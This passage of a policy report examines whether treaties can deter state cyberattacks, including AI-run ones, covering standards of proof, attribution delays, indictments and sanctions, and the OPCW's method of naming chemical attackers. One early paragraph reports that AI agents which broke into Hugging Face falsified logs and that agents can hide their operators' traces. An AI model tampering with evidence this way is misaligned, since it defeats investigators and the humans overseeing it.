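The models above take the quality of the evidence as given. Jon Lindsay, in *Tipping the Scales* (2015), argues that this quality depends on the stakes. The victim of a minor intrusion will seldom pay for a long investigation or expose an intelligence source, but the victim of a crippling attack may do both. A valuable target also takes more work to study and enter, which gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake that reveals who they are. On this argument, anonymous attacks are common when the stakes are low and rare when they are high. Lindsay concludes that the threat of punishment can protect high-value targets, while defence is the better investment for the rest.

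AI agents weaken the part of this argument that concerns the attacker's mistakes. Investigators look for human habits, such as working hours, language and reused tools, and an operator who delegates the work to agents may leave fewer traces of them. If several governments use the same model, its coding style doesn't show which of them was responsible. Agents can also tamper with evidence, and the ones that broke into Hugging Face reportedly falsified logs. One operator can also spread an operation across a thousand small targets, so that no victim loses enough to justify a serious investigation.

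Repeated intrusions raise the operator's risk of exposure, however. If each intrusion had a 1% chance of exposing the operator, 300 intrusions would have a 95% chance of doing so. This assumes that the chances are independent and that somebody connects the cases, but an agent that hides its traces well once may do so every time. An operator who rents a model also can't be sure what records the provider has kept, though one with its own copy has less to worry about. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, argues that deterrence in cyberspace is possible because attackers can't be certain of staying hidden.

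Lindsay's argument about victims holds up better. A state that has lost its power grid will still spend heavily to find the culprit, and few governments are likely to have had both the means and a motive. His conclusion therefore probably holds for a single large attack but probably fails for a campaign of small ones, unless the victims pool their evidence and the treaty treats the campaign as one violation.

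### A standard of proof for a treaty

A treaty can set in advance how sure the parties must be before they punish, which supplies some of the commitment that a single victim lacks. For example, the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban names perpetrators on "reasonable grounds". Baliga told Kellogg Insight that governments should react very aggressively once the evidence meets a standard of proof, but consider holding back when the evidence is noisy.

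How confident the parties should be before punishing a state depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If punishing an innocent state does three times as much harm as punishing a guilty one does good, they should require 75% confidence. If it does nine times as much harm, they should require 90%. A stricter standard protects innocent states but lets more violators escape. Suppose investigators can reach 75% confidence in six cases out of ten, but 90% in only three. Moving to the stricter standard would then double the penalty needed in the earlier grid example, from 148 to about 296.

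The treaty should require evidence from the incident itself as well as a minimum level of confidence. If the only test were 75% confidence, State A would be judged guilty of every new attack before anyone had examined the evidence, because it carried out 80% of past attacks. A would then gain nothing by holding back, and B could attack without being punished. The treaty could require, for instance, evidence at least four times as likely if the accused is guilty as if it is innocent. The code pointing to B would just meet that requirement, but confidence in B's guilt would be only 50%, so investigators would need more evidence before the parties could punish B.

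The standard must also cover what the accused did wrong. Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* that knowing who attacked is not enough for deterrence, because culpability is also hard to judge. For AI agents, the treaty would have to settle whether carelessness makes a party culpable.

Penalties could rise with investigators' confidence that they have identified the right party. Suppose they reach 90% confidence in three violations out of ten, and between 60% and 90% in another four. If only the three clear cases draw a penalty of 100, the average penalty per violation is 30. Adding a penalty of 20 for the four less certain cases raises the average to 38. An operator would also gain less from planting false clues, because doubt would reduce the penalty without cancelling it.

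But a milder option can weaken deterrence if governments start using it in clear cases too. If they imposed 20 in all seven cases, the expected penalty would fall to 14. Baliga and colleagues find the same danger in their model, where giving the defender a weaker weapon can encourage attacks but giving it a stronger one never does. A treaty with a sliding scale would therefore have to make the full penalty compulsory once the evidence met the higher standard. The milder penalties should be ones the parties can reverse and compensate for, such as suspending export licences, because at 60% to 90% confidence they would hit the wrong state 10% to 40% of the time.

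## How long states take to name an attacker

A treaty's standard of proof sets how sure the parties must be before they punish, but not how long they take to become sure or how long they then wait to say so. After past cyber operations, governments have named some culprits within weeks and others only after years, and much of the difference has little to do with how hard the culprit was to find.

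### Nine operations

The table lists nine operations that governments have blamed on other states, from the quickest attribution to the slowest. *Attribution* (2021), a study by the German research institute SWP, is the source of most dates for the five cases behind the European Union's first cyber sanctions: WannaCry, NotPetya, Cloud Hopper, and the operations against the Bundestag and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A dash means that no company or independent researcher had clearly identified a culprit before officials did.

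| Operation | Start | Discovery | First private attribution | First official attribution | Days from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish energy facilities (sabotage) | 29 Dec 2025 | Same day | 23 Jan 2026 (ESET) | 15 Jan 2026, Russia | 17 |
| Sony Pictures (data stolen and destroyed) | Late Nov 2014 | Late Nov 2014 | – | 19 Dec 2014, North Korea | About 25 |
| Viasat (satellite modems disabled) | 24 Feb 2022 | Same day | Mar 2022 (SentinelLabs) | 10 May 2022, Russia | 75 |
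| OPCW (attempted Wi-Fi break-in) | 13 Apr 2018 | Same day | – | 4 Oct 2018, Russia | 174 |
| WannaCry (worm that locked files for ransom) | 12 May 2017 | Same day | Late May 2017 (Symantec) | 18 Dec 2017, North Korea | 220 |
| NotPetya (worm that wiped data) | 27 Jun 2017 | Same day | 30 Jun 2017 (ESET) | Mid-Feb 2018, Russia | About 230 |
| Bundestag (German parliament's emails stolen) | 30 Apr 2015 | May 2015 | Jun 2015 (Claudio Guarnieri) | Mid-2016, Russia | About 400 |
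| SolarWinds (spying through software updates) | Sep 2019 | Dec 2020 | – | 15 Apr 2021, Russia | About 590 |
| Cloud Hopper (industrial espionage) | 2016 | By Apr 2017 | Apr 2017 (PwC and BAE Systems) | Dec 2018, China | More than 700 |

The median delay is 220 days, about seven months. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so the figure is only a rough guide. For the destructive attacks, the count starts on the day of the damage, although the intruders had usually entered the network earlier.

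In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit five days after the theft. France took ten years to officially blame Russian military intelligence for a 2015 attack on the broadcaster TV5 Monde. Early suspicion had fallen on Islamic State, which the attackers had claimed to represent.

Poland was quick to name a suspect because its government spoke before the investigation was complete. The attackers hit 30 wind and solar installations and a large plant that supplies heat and power. According to the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026), Prime Minister Donald Tusk said everything pointed to groups directly linked to Russian services. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid in December* notes that he offered no hard evidence.

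Investigators then disagreed about which Russian service was responsible. The security company ESET blamed Sandworm (Miller, 2026, *Russian government hackers blamed for major recent cyberattack on Polish energy grid*). Western governments link that group to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. A week later Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, pointed to a group linked to the FSB, the domestic security service (Krychkovska, 2026, *Poland believes Russian intelligence hackers were behind cyberattacks on country's energy facilities*). Both services belong to the Russian state, so the disagreement wouldn't prevent a treaty body from holding Russia responsible, but it would matter for sanctions against a particular unit.

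The forensic work took much longer. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes an attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. Investigators needed more than three months to work out that the intruder had entered through a private mobile network connecting industrial equipment. They published this finding almost seven months after Tusk's accusation.

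### When an attribution becomes official

The delay depends on which statement counts as official. In the Bundestag case, the head of Germany's domestic intelligence service blamed the Russian state in mid-2016, but the government as a whole did so only in autumn 2018, about three and a half years after the break-in. For WannaCry, SWP dates the formal American and British accusation to December 2017, but elsewhere the same study gives June for the United States and October for Britain, apparently counting less formal statements. American agencies said in January 2021 that the SolarWinds operation was probably Russian, three months before they named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

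Later attributions are often more precise. The United States, Britain and three close allies blamed the Russian government for NotPetya about eight months after the attack. After 15 months, Britain specified which hacking groups belonged to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. British and American officials identified the unit responsible as Unit 74455 after about 32 months, and American prosecutors charged six of its officers after 40 months. A state that only wanted to retaliate against Russia could have acted on the first statement, but prosecutors had to identify individual officers before charging them.

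European sanctions took longer still. In four of SWP's five cases, they came between 19 and 31 months after the first official attribution, and in the fifth, the Bundestag case, more than four years after. Some of this delay was a one-off, because the EU had no legal basis for cyber sanctions until May 2019, two years after WannaCry. But the EU then took another 14 months to use the new power.

SWP gives several reasons for the slow pace. Every member state must agree to sanctions, few can investigate such attacks themselves, and those that can are reluctant to share intelligence. People on the sanctions list can also challenge the decision in court. A treaty that required unanimous consent for each penalty would probably face similar delays.

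### What the databases count

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project, collects far more cases. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024 and draws on more than 220 public sources. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which covers attributions since 2022, shows that most come within four months of an incident's start, but a significant number come much later, some after 50 months or more.

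The four-month figure combines government statements and indictments with technical reports by security companies, leaks by officials and claims of responsibility by attackers, so it doesn't measure how quickly governments act. A ransomware gang may claim an attack to press its victim to pay, which requires no investigation. The tracker counts each public attribution separately, so one incident can appear several times. Most attributions from democracies are technical reports, with official statements a distant second.

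A company can publish quickly because it usually needs only to match malware and servers to a known hacking group. It doesn't have to prove who gave the order, and a mistake won't start a dispute between governments. Officials often wait until they are more certain. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that it took longer than private companies to name the Viasat attacker because it needed 95% to 100% confidence, according to ITPro's *Five Eyes and US governments finally confirm Russia was behind Ukrainian government* (2022). A treaty standard of 75% or 90% would be less strict, so parties might be able to act sooner.

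Another reason legal attributions are slow is that prosecutors need evidence that a court will accept, as well as names, and they often can't use intelligence from secret sources. EuRepoC finds that official statements usually come with less published evidence than technical reports or indictments do. Some of the time before an official statement must therefore be spent on private checks and political decisions, as well as on preparing evidence for the public.

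Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared only official attributions to other states. Of the 164 they studied, the United States made 109, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan 6. They found that governments increasingly coordinate these statements with allies. EuRepoC calls joint attributions exceptionally rare, but it counts them among a much larger number of company reports and other claims.

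### Where the time goes

The delay before a state publicly names an attacker has up to five parts, some of which can overlap: the time before anyone notices the intrusion, the forensic work, clearing intelligence for release, coordinating with allies, and waiting for a suitable political moment.

Espionage can go unnoticed for a long time. The SolarWinds intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software, and nobody discovered them for about 15 months. By contrast, victims noticed WannaCry and NotPetya within hours because the attacks made computers unusable. After the SolarWinds discovery, governments took only about four months to blame the SVR. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) dates the discovery to early December 2020 and the American and British accusation to 15 April 2021.

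Forensic work is often quick when the attacker has reused old tools. On 19 December 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack (Levine, Thomas and Cloherty, 2014, *Sony Hacking*). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, the malware shared code and encryption methods with earlier North Korean programs and contained internet addresses that had communicated with known North Korean systems. Sony had also reported the attack within hours, which helped investigators.

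The attempt to hack the OPCW required even less investigation. After a British tip-off, Dutch officers caught four Russian agents in a car beside its headquarters with equipment for breaking into the Wi-Fi. Call logs on the agents' phones linked them to GRU headquarters.

A government that knows who the attacker is must decide what it can reveal. The FBI said it was withholding some of its evidence about the Sony attack to protect sources and methods. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, explain that an accusation can show attackers how investigators are watching them, which can lead them to change their methods or go silent. An intelligence service may prefer to keep watching. Dutch intelligence reportedly hacked into a Russian group's network in 2014 and gained access to the cameras in its building, but this became public only in 2018.

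Legal reform could lengthen this stage. Eichensehr (2020) proposes that international law should require governments to publish enough evidence for others to check or corroborate their accusations. This would make hasty or dishonest accusations harder, but officials would have to clear more secret material for release before accusing anyone. Tusk's accusation, made 17 days after the attack, might not have met this requirement.

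Gathering support from allies also takes time. The Dutch government used the six months after the OPCW arrests partly to decide whether to go public and partly to campaign, with Britain and the United States, for statements from other countries. Within a day of the announcement, 17 other states and two international organisations had supported it in some way. A quicker announcement would probably have attracted less support.

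Finally, a government may wait for a useful political moment. According to Egloff and Smeets, the United States used its 2014 indictment of Chinese military hackers as leverage, unsealing it during preparations for a presidential summit with China. On 10 May 2022, governments blamed Russia for the Viasat attack (Kuehn 2023). Britain's annual cybersecurity conference opened the same day, which suggests that it influenced the timing, although British officials said they took so long because they needed to be nearly certain.

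The purpose of an accusation can also affect how long a government is willing to wait before making it. CFR's *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions* describes how accusations can be used against a specific threat in the short term, to shape rules of conduct in the medium term, and to build customary international law in the long term. A warning that helps companies block an attack loses value quickly, but a government can wait for allies before making a statement about acceptable conduct.

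### How much does politics explain?

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that "attribution is what states make of it", because it depends on skill, time and the political stakes as well as the forensic evidence.

The best statistical evidence, from Lee's Stanford thesis *Strategic Publicity* (2021), is more mixed. The thesis collected American government attributions to other states between 2010 and 2020. Their timing varied widely, but neither relations with the accused country, American domestic politics, nor earlier accusations by private companies systematically affected it.

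Lee found that the government attributes attacks through four channels: technical alerts, criminal charges, official policy statements and unofficial ones. In the two cases she studied closely, an Iranian operation called Ababil and a Russian one called Dragonfly 2.0, the timing of attribution depended partly on factors specific to the agencies making it.

Politics may still have influenced the timing in particular cases, such as the Chinese indictment. It may speed up one accusation and delay another, leaving no clear pattern across a decade. But these findings count against treating every delay as a calculated choice by a unified government. The Justice Department may be ready to charge hackers whom an intelligence agency still wants to watch. A treaty could reduce this kind of delay by making one body in each state responsible for attribution and giving it a deadline.

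### What better forensics could shorten

Better forensics would mainly help investigators notice intrusions sooner and trace them faster. In the SolarWinds case, earlier detection could have removed up to 15 of the 19 months between the intrusion and the naming of the attacker. An AI provider's records might similarly speed up the investigation of AI-run intrusions like those of 2025 and 2026.

Faster forensic work would barely shorten many other delays. Symantec had linked WannaCry to a North Korean hacking group by late May 2017, less than three weeks after the outbreak. Even if it had done so on the first day, and every later step had come earlier by the same amount, the official accusation would still have taken about 200 days. In the OPCW case, the Dutch had the agents and their equipment from the start, so faster forensic work could have saved almost no time.

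Forensics could shorten the clearance stage in some cases. If investigators can publish evidence from the victim's own computers, the government has less need to reveal a secret source. Stronger evidence may also persuade allies sooner. But even with strong evidence, a government may still choose not to accuse a country with which it is negotiating a trade deal.

### The earlier, private date

A government that plans to retaliate in secret can act as soon as it is confident enough of the attacker's identity, without waiting for allies or for permission to publish. The American and British signals intelligence agencies had linked the WannaCry attack to North Korea with moderate confidence by June 2017, at most 49 days after it began, but the public accusation came on day 220. In the OPCW case, private attribution was effectively immediate, while public attribution took 174 days.

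Moderate confidence might not have justified retaliation, so Britain or the United States could plausibly have considered it after 49 days at the earliest. The full public delay still matters for deterring other states, and for sanctions and other penalties that need allies' support.

Nobody outside government can calculate how long states take, on average, to identify an attacker privately. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, notes that rivals often keep an attack secret between them to avoid escalation. A victim may know the culprit from the start, because some attackers quietly identify themselves to make demands.

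### Cases nobody attributes

Averages also leave out operations that nobody ever attributes. Suppose investigators attribute 45 out of 100 operations within four months and another 15 later, and never attribute the remaining 40. A database of attributions would show that 75% came within four months. But an operator planning an attack would face only a 45% chance of attribution in that time.

EuRepoC reports that someone eventually names an attacker for the vast majority of the incidents it records, so the distortion within its own data may be smaller than in this example. But like any public database, it misses intrusions that nobody has noticed or that victims have kept quiet. The attribution may also come from a company or the attacker, neither of which can impose a penalty. According to Rupp and Paulus, in August 2023 EuRepoC listed only 259 incidents as attributed by the government or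 another state body of the victim's country.

EuRepoC also finds that attribution is becoming faster, but warns that later attributions of old operations could change its averages. For example, any delay recorded so far for an incident that began in 2025 must be less than two years. If a government names the culprit behind one of these incidents in 2030, the average for 2025 will rise.

In the earlier inequality, the delays in the table affect only t, the time before a penalty arrives. Operations that nobody attributes lower a, the chance of correct attribution, or d, the chance of detection. An operator that used the four-month figure for t and assumed certain attribution would greatly overestimate its risk of punishment.

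## Whether naming and punishing hackers has changed what states do

Even quick, accurate attribution doesn't deter an attacker who can live with what follows. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point in his January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?". Governments were then debating how to detect secret nuclear tests under a proposed ban, and Iklé thought they were neglecting what to do after detecting one. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that a state will still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". In the earlier grid example, even an attacker certain to be detected and correctly identified would face only a 30% chance of punishment.

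Iklé distinguished responses that restore the victim's position from those that leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Suppose two states agree not to use AI against each other's power grids, and one breaks the agreement. If the other merely resumes the preparations it had given up, the violator has lost nothing by trying. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A stronger response, such as a military build-up, deters better but costs the victim money and risks an arms race. He expected governments to hesitate because they often care more about their long-term policies than about answering one violation. He didn't expect world opinion to make up for that hesitation, since people forget quickly.

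### Whom the penalties reach

Governments have answered state hacking mainly by naming the culprit, bringing criminal charges, imposing sanctions, expelling officers and dismantling the attackers' equipment.

Criminal charges are the best-documented measure. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) covers 24 American cases against 93 foreigners whom prosecutors had linked to a state, or whom the researchers had reason to link to one. Police had arrested only 6% of them, and the researchers identify none of those arrested as a serving officer. Karim Baratov, for example, was a criminal who helped Russian intelligence break into Yahoo, and police caught him in Canada. Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian arrested in Turkey, pleaded guilty to hacking an engineering company in Vermont, but President Obama pardoned him during negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. But officers who travel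 run some risk. Belgium extradited a Chinese intelligence officer to the United States in 2018, although his charges didn't involve hacking.

The Internet Governance Project counted only indictments that explicitly accused a state-backed hacker, and found 14 between 2014 and 2019. They named 66 defendants and led to two arrests, extraditions or convictions. Another 25 indictments, of ordinary cybercriminals, led to 13 such outcomes. A state hacker's risk of arrest is far below the roughly 30% that Tyler reports as the minimum for influencing behaviour.

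Sanctions can be imposed without an arrest, but many of the people sanctioned have little to lose. Help Net Security's *Sanctions won’t stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”* reports that a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research organisation in London, concluded that asset freezes and travel bans mostly fail to deter intelligence officers. Sanctions work better against the businesses that hackers rely on, such as hosting companies and services that disguise cryptocurrency payments, because these need access to the world economy. North Korean hackers, for instance, still steal cryptocurrency but now struggle to turn it into usable money. EU Cyber Direct's *The risk of making offensive cyber the new shiny silver bullet* reports that the EU's cyber sanctions list has grown to 19 people and 7 organisations. The latest additions include Chinese companies involved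 in state-linked hacking and, for the first time, an Iranian organisation.

In 2018 the Dutch government caught four Russian officers outside the chemical weapons organisation and expelled them. They held diplomatic passports, and American prosecutors had no charges ready against them. Naming them later did more damage than the expulsion, because once the names were public, the investigative group Bellingcat used a vehicle register to identify 305 probable members of Russian military intelligence.

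Police can also disable the equipment hackers use. In July 2025, police from 12 countries took down much of the infrastructure of NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic until they fail. They also arrested two people and issued seven arrest warrants. Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2026), in *2025 Cyber Activity Balance*, report that the group was back within a week, attacking more often and focusing more on critical infrastructure.

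### What the studies found

Hinck and Maurer compared criminal charges with other responses and examined the effects of charges in five countries. They concluded that charges don't appear to harm hostile states enough to make them stop. They considered charges more useful for disrupting particular hackers, supporting sanctions and rallying allies, much as police work reduces organised crime without ending it. Their study can't show how much hacking would have occurred without the charges, because it has no comparable group of states that didn't face them.

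*Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, is more optimistic. It examines "bare" indictments, which accuse people in countries that have no extradition treaty with the United States. Through case studies of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, it argues that the label of criminal outcast can itself be a penalty. The label tends to deter hackers who want status, because it denies them that status. For those who want excitement, it tends to outweigh the appeal of hacking. It tends not to deter those who want money. North Korea fits this last case. In October 2018, a month after American prosecutors charged a North Korean over the Sony and WannaCry attacks, the FBI warned that the country would keep targeting banks.

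The dissertation acknowledges that nobody has rigorously proven that indictments deter hackers. Hackers' motives are also hard to establish independently, and if a researcher infers them partly from how hackers react to indictments, the theory will seem to fit whatever happens. A military unit ordered to black out a neighbouring country may also have none of these motives.

European researchers have looked at the whole range of penalties. The SWP working paper *EU Cyber Posture: Why deterrence does not work (yet)*, which EuRepoC announced in August 2025, analyses deterrence measures alongside the growth of cyber incidents, and its title states its conclusion. Rising attacks are evidence that penalties have not solved the problem. They are weaker evidence that penalties have no effect, because governments punish more when they are attacked more, so penalties and attacks would tend to rise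 together even if each penalty prevented some attacks. Also in August 2025, Bendiek and Bund (2025) wrote in *Das Janus-Prinzip* that the effect of the EU's diplomatic responses is highly disputed.

Rottinger and colleagues counted 179 operations against EU targets in 2025, down from 211 in 2024. It was the first fall since the pandemic, and the average operation was slightly less severe. But the number of targets hit rose from 357 to 388, because more operations spread through shared suppliers. Operations recorded outside the EU fell by about 18%, slightly more than the 15% fall inside it, so there is little reason to credit European penalties for the decline. The share of Russian operations meant to disrupt rather than spy rose from 55% to 69%.

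### The best case for deterrence

The strongest evidence that penalties can change a state's behaviour comes from China. In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from American companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. American prosecutors had never before publicly accused a foreign state of involvement in hacking. A month later, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had told military hackers which files about the C-17 transport plane and the F-35 fighter to steal. The United States also threatened sanctions. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would hack to help its own companies. The deal did not cover ordinary espionage against governments.

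Security companies then reported a large drop in Chinese theft from American firms. One of them, FireEye, dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. That timing suggests that the agreement didn't cause the whole drop, and it is consistent with a reaction to the charges and the arrest. According to Hinck and Maurer, later reporting indicated that Chinese officials took Su Bin's arrest more seriously than the charges against the five officers, whom the United States couldn't arrest. That account relies on a book co-written by John Carlin, who led the push for such charges at the Justice Department and so had a stake in their success.

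Xi was also reorganising the armed forces at the time, which could have reduced hacking regardless of what Washington did. When researchers reported more thefts of trade secrets in late 2017 and early 2018, some argued that the hacking had moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. That move would explain much of the quiet period.

The hackers may instead have become harder to detect. The companies could count only the intrusions they found, and the campaign known as Cloud Hopper went undiscovered until about 2017. Its hackers broke into firms that manage other companies' computers, which gave them a way into hundreds of businesses at once. American prosecutors later alleged that the scheme had run for 12 years, including the months when reported thefts were falling.

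These explanations could all be true. Fear of American penalties probably explains why China signed, since it had little else to gain from publicly promising to stop something it denied doing. It is much less clear how far that fear explains the fall in thefts.

The relapse is easier to interpret. For three years after the agreement, American charges against Chinese hackers covered only conduct from before September 2015 or avoided accusing the Chinese state. The 2017 charges against three employees of the company Boyusec, for example, did not mention the government, although researchers had linked the firm to the Ministry of State Security. The company closed a month later. Washington did not formally accuse China of breaking the agreement until December 2018, when it charged two hackers over the Cloud Hopper hacking campaign and twelve allies issued supporting statements. The Justice Department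 reportedly also wanted sanctions on several Chinese firms, but the Treasury thought they would escalate the trade war too far.

By then the United States had imposed tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of trade, partly because of Chinese espionage. The tariffs were a much heavier penalty than any indictment, but they were also a response to many other complaints about trade and technology. China couldn't expect to end them just by ending the hacking, so they gave it little incentive to stop. If the threat of sanctions did reduce theft in 2015, its effect faded within about two years. The effect of the publicised crackdown on drunk driving that Tyler describes faded in much the same way.

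### Why success is hard to see

An attack that deterrence prevents leaves no record. Researchers can only compare the attacks they know about before and after a penalty, and that number also depends on how many attacks defenders detect. Suppose there are 100 attacks a year and defenders detect half of them:

| Situation | Attacks | Share detected | Attacks on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 100 | 50% | 50 |
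| Penalty deters 30 attacks, and detection improves | 70 | 80% | 56 |
| Penalty deters nobody, and attackers hide better | 100 | 30% | 30 |

In the second case, a penalty that worked looks like a failure in the record. In the third, a penalty that had no effect appears to have cut attacks by 40%. Part of the drop after 2014 could likewise have had a cause other than punishment.

Rottinger and colleagues face the same difficulty with recent Chinese activity. Only 4 of the 34 operations that EuRepoC records as Chinese in 2025 were aimed at EU members. The low count may reflect restraint towards Europe, but Chinese hackers also work quietly, and victims often don't disclose intrusions. Some groups linked to the Chinese state may be using ransomware to make espionage look like ordinary crime. If they are doing so in response to earlier accusations, those accusations have changed how the groups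 operate and made their later operations harder to attribute.

Attackers can also move to different targets, as NoName057(16) did after the police operation. Russia's attempted hacks of the chemical weapons organisation and the World Anti-Doping Agency were partly a reaction to exposure, because both bodies were investigating Russian conduct and Moscow wanted to discredit them. Counting only attacks on the original targets would make such a shift look like deterrence.

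Since no government will randomise its charges against hackers, as the Czech town did with its speeding tickets, a more realistic test would compare two kinds of hacking by the same state, only one of which brings penalties. The United States charged Chinese hackers with stealing trade secrets but brought no charges for the theft of 21.5 million people's records from its Office of Personnel Management, which it treated as ordinary espionage. If penalties worked, theft from companies should have fallen relative to spying on governments. Better concealment or a reorganisation would probably have affected both, so they would be unlikely to explain a relative fall. The comparison would be fair only if investigators could detect both kinds of hacking equally well.

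### Were the penalties too weak?

Supporters of deterrence reply that governments have hardly tried it. The Stimson Center, in a paper funded by Microsoft, argues that low-level attacks persist because governments have not applied deterrence consistently or fully. On this view, governments have mostly identified attackers and then done little, so the record is not evidence against attribution backed by heavy penalties.

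Much of the evidence supports this reply. None of the charges that Hinck and Maurer studied named a high-ranking official. In 2025, EuRepoC found only one incident that drew a political response from more than one EU member state, and no joint attribution of any specific incident against an EU member. A travel ban on a few officers is unlikely to outweigh the value of a stolen aircraft design. In *Beyond Resilience*, Burilkov argues that capable states will often accept harsher consequences when their strategic gains remain large. Burilkov wants Europe to make its penalties predictable and cumulative.

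But the penalties were weak for reasons that would also affect a new agreement. The Treasury's objection in 2018 fits Iklé's prediction that an injured government will protect a policy it values more. The Stimson Center adds that states avoid harsh penalties for espionage because they spy too and don't want the same treatment. Allies may hold back because the violation doesn't threaten them. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's. There may also be few penalties left to impose on some attackers. *The Attribution Dividend* (Bendiek, Bund and Kerttunen, 2024) says that wider confrontations with the main hostile states have already used up most of the available sanctions.

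Governments might punish a hack that caused a deadly blackout much more severely than the theft of trade secrets. In 2018, the State Department listed among its aims for cyber deterrence a "continued absence" of cyberattacks serious enough to count as a use of force against the United States or its allies, which implies that there had been none. Fear of military retaliation may be the reason, in which case deterrence has worked best where there is the least evidence of it. But such attacks are also difficult, and outside a war few states have much reason to attempt one. The record of indictments and sanctions doesn't show which explanation is right, because it mostly concerns lesser acts.

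A ban on using AI against power grids would avoid one obstacle to punishing espionage, which is that states that spy have reason to prefer weak penalties. A state that keeps its own AI out of other countries' grids can agree to a harsh penalty because it would expect to be punished only if investigators blamed it by mistake. But a state that wants to keep hidden access to a rival's grid in case of war would have the same reason to prefer weak penalties as a state that spies.

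## How the chemical weapons treaty body names perpetrators

When a government accuses another state of hacking, it relies on its own investigation, so outsiders must decide how far to trust it. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, have instead given an international team the job of identifying perpetrators. The team is part of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's oversight body in The Hague. Between 2020 and 2026 it published five reports on who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. An AI agreement could copy much of the team's method but would need to work faster.

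### How the OPCW gained the power to blame

Syria joined the convention in 2013, during its civil war, but reports of chemical attacks continued. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used chemicals as weapons. The mission could report where and when an attack happened, but it had no authority to name the perpetrators.

In 2015, the UN Security Council created a second body for that purpose, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together. Its investigators blamed the Syrian government for at least three chlorine attacks and for an attack with the nerve agent sarin in April 2017, and they blamed Islamic State for using mustard gas. They could work fairly quickly, and named the government in the sarin case within seven months. But the mechanism needed the Council's approval to continue, and Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the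 renewal, so the mandate ran out in November 2017.

Western governments then turned to the convention's members, none of whom has a veto. Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, argued in a speech to them on 26 June 2018 that naming perpetrators was already part of the OPCW's technical work, so the treaty needed no amendment (quoted in Shany and Schmitt, 2020, *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*). The next day the members voted 82 to 24 to have OPCW staff identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria. Years later, Russia and Syria still called the resulting team illegal.

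The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It can take up a Syrian case only if the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or probably used, and if the joint mechanism reached no final conclusion. Under the same 2018 decision, any other member that suspects a chemical attack on its territory can ask the OPCW for help identifying the perpetrators.

### The Kafr Zeita investigation

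In its latest report, which sets out its methods in detail, the team blames the Syrian air force for an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, when government forces were trying to stop the opposition from advancing on the city of Hama (OPCW, 2026). A cylinder hit a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital and released chlorine. The attack injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more.

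The Fact-Finding Mission confirmed in January 2022 that a chlorine cylinder had been used as a weapon. The team opened its own investigation in March 2024. By December 2025 it had reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples, and had consulted nine outside experts.

Much of the evidence came from the cylinder, which the OPCW had stored since April 2017. Chemists developed a test for a compound that forms when chlorine reacts with the type of paint used on the cylinder. They found 21 times as much of this compound near the cylinder's neck as on its body, which suggested that the gas had escaped from the top. A photograph taken about 15 hours after the attack showed the broken brass valve had turned red-brown. In laboratory tests, chlorine gas turned similar brass that colour within 30 minutes, whereas bleach turned it black-green and hydrochloric acid browned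 it only slightly.

The team then tested whether the government's opponents could have staged the attack. If they had brought in an empty commercial cylinder, they would have needed skilled chemists to reproduce the pattern of traces with several substances, and the team found no sign of such an operation. If they had reused a cylinder from an earlier attack, its brass should have lost its fresh colour. Photographs of a cylinder from the later Saraqib attack showed a visible change within 14 days, and nobody had reported another chlorine attack near Kafr Zeita recently enough for the brass to still look fresh.

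The weapon's design was also evidence against staging. As far as the team knew, this was the first chlorine cylinder dropped in a metal cradle with three stabilising fins, a design that Syrian forces later used regularly. Anyone trying to frame the government would probably have copied a weapon it was already known to use.

To find out who dropped the cylinder, the team proceeded largely by elimination. Its experts simulated more than 40,000 trajectories. They concluded that a plane would have had to fly implausibly low and slowly, and 22 witnesses had described a helicopter. From the cylinder's size and weight, the team identified the helicopter as a Mi-8/17. It then examined 13 airbases within range:

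- Opposition groups, which had no known aircraft, held six of them.
- One was too close to the front line.
- Satellite images showed no Mi-8/17 at another two.

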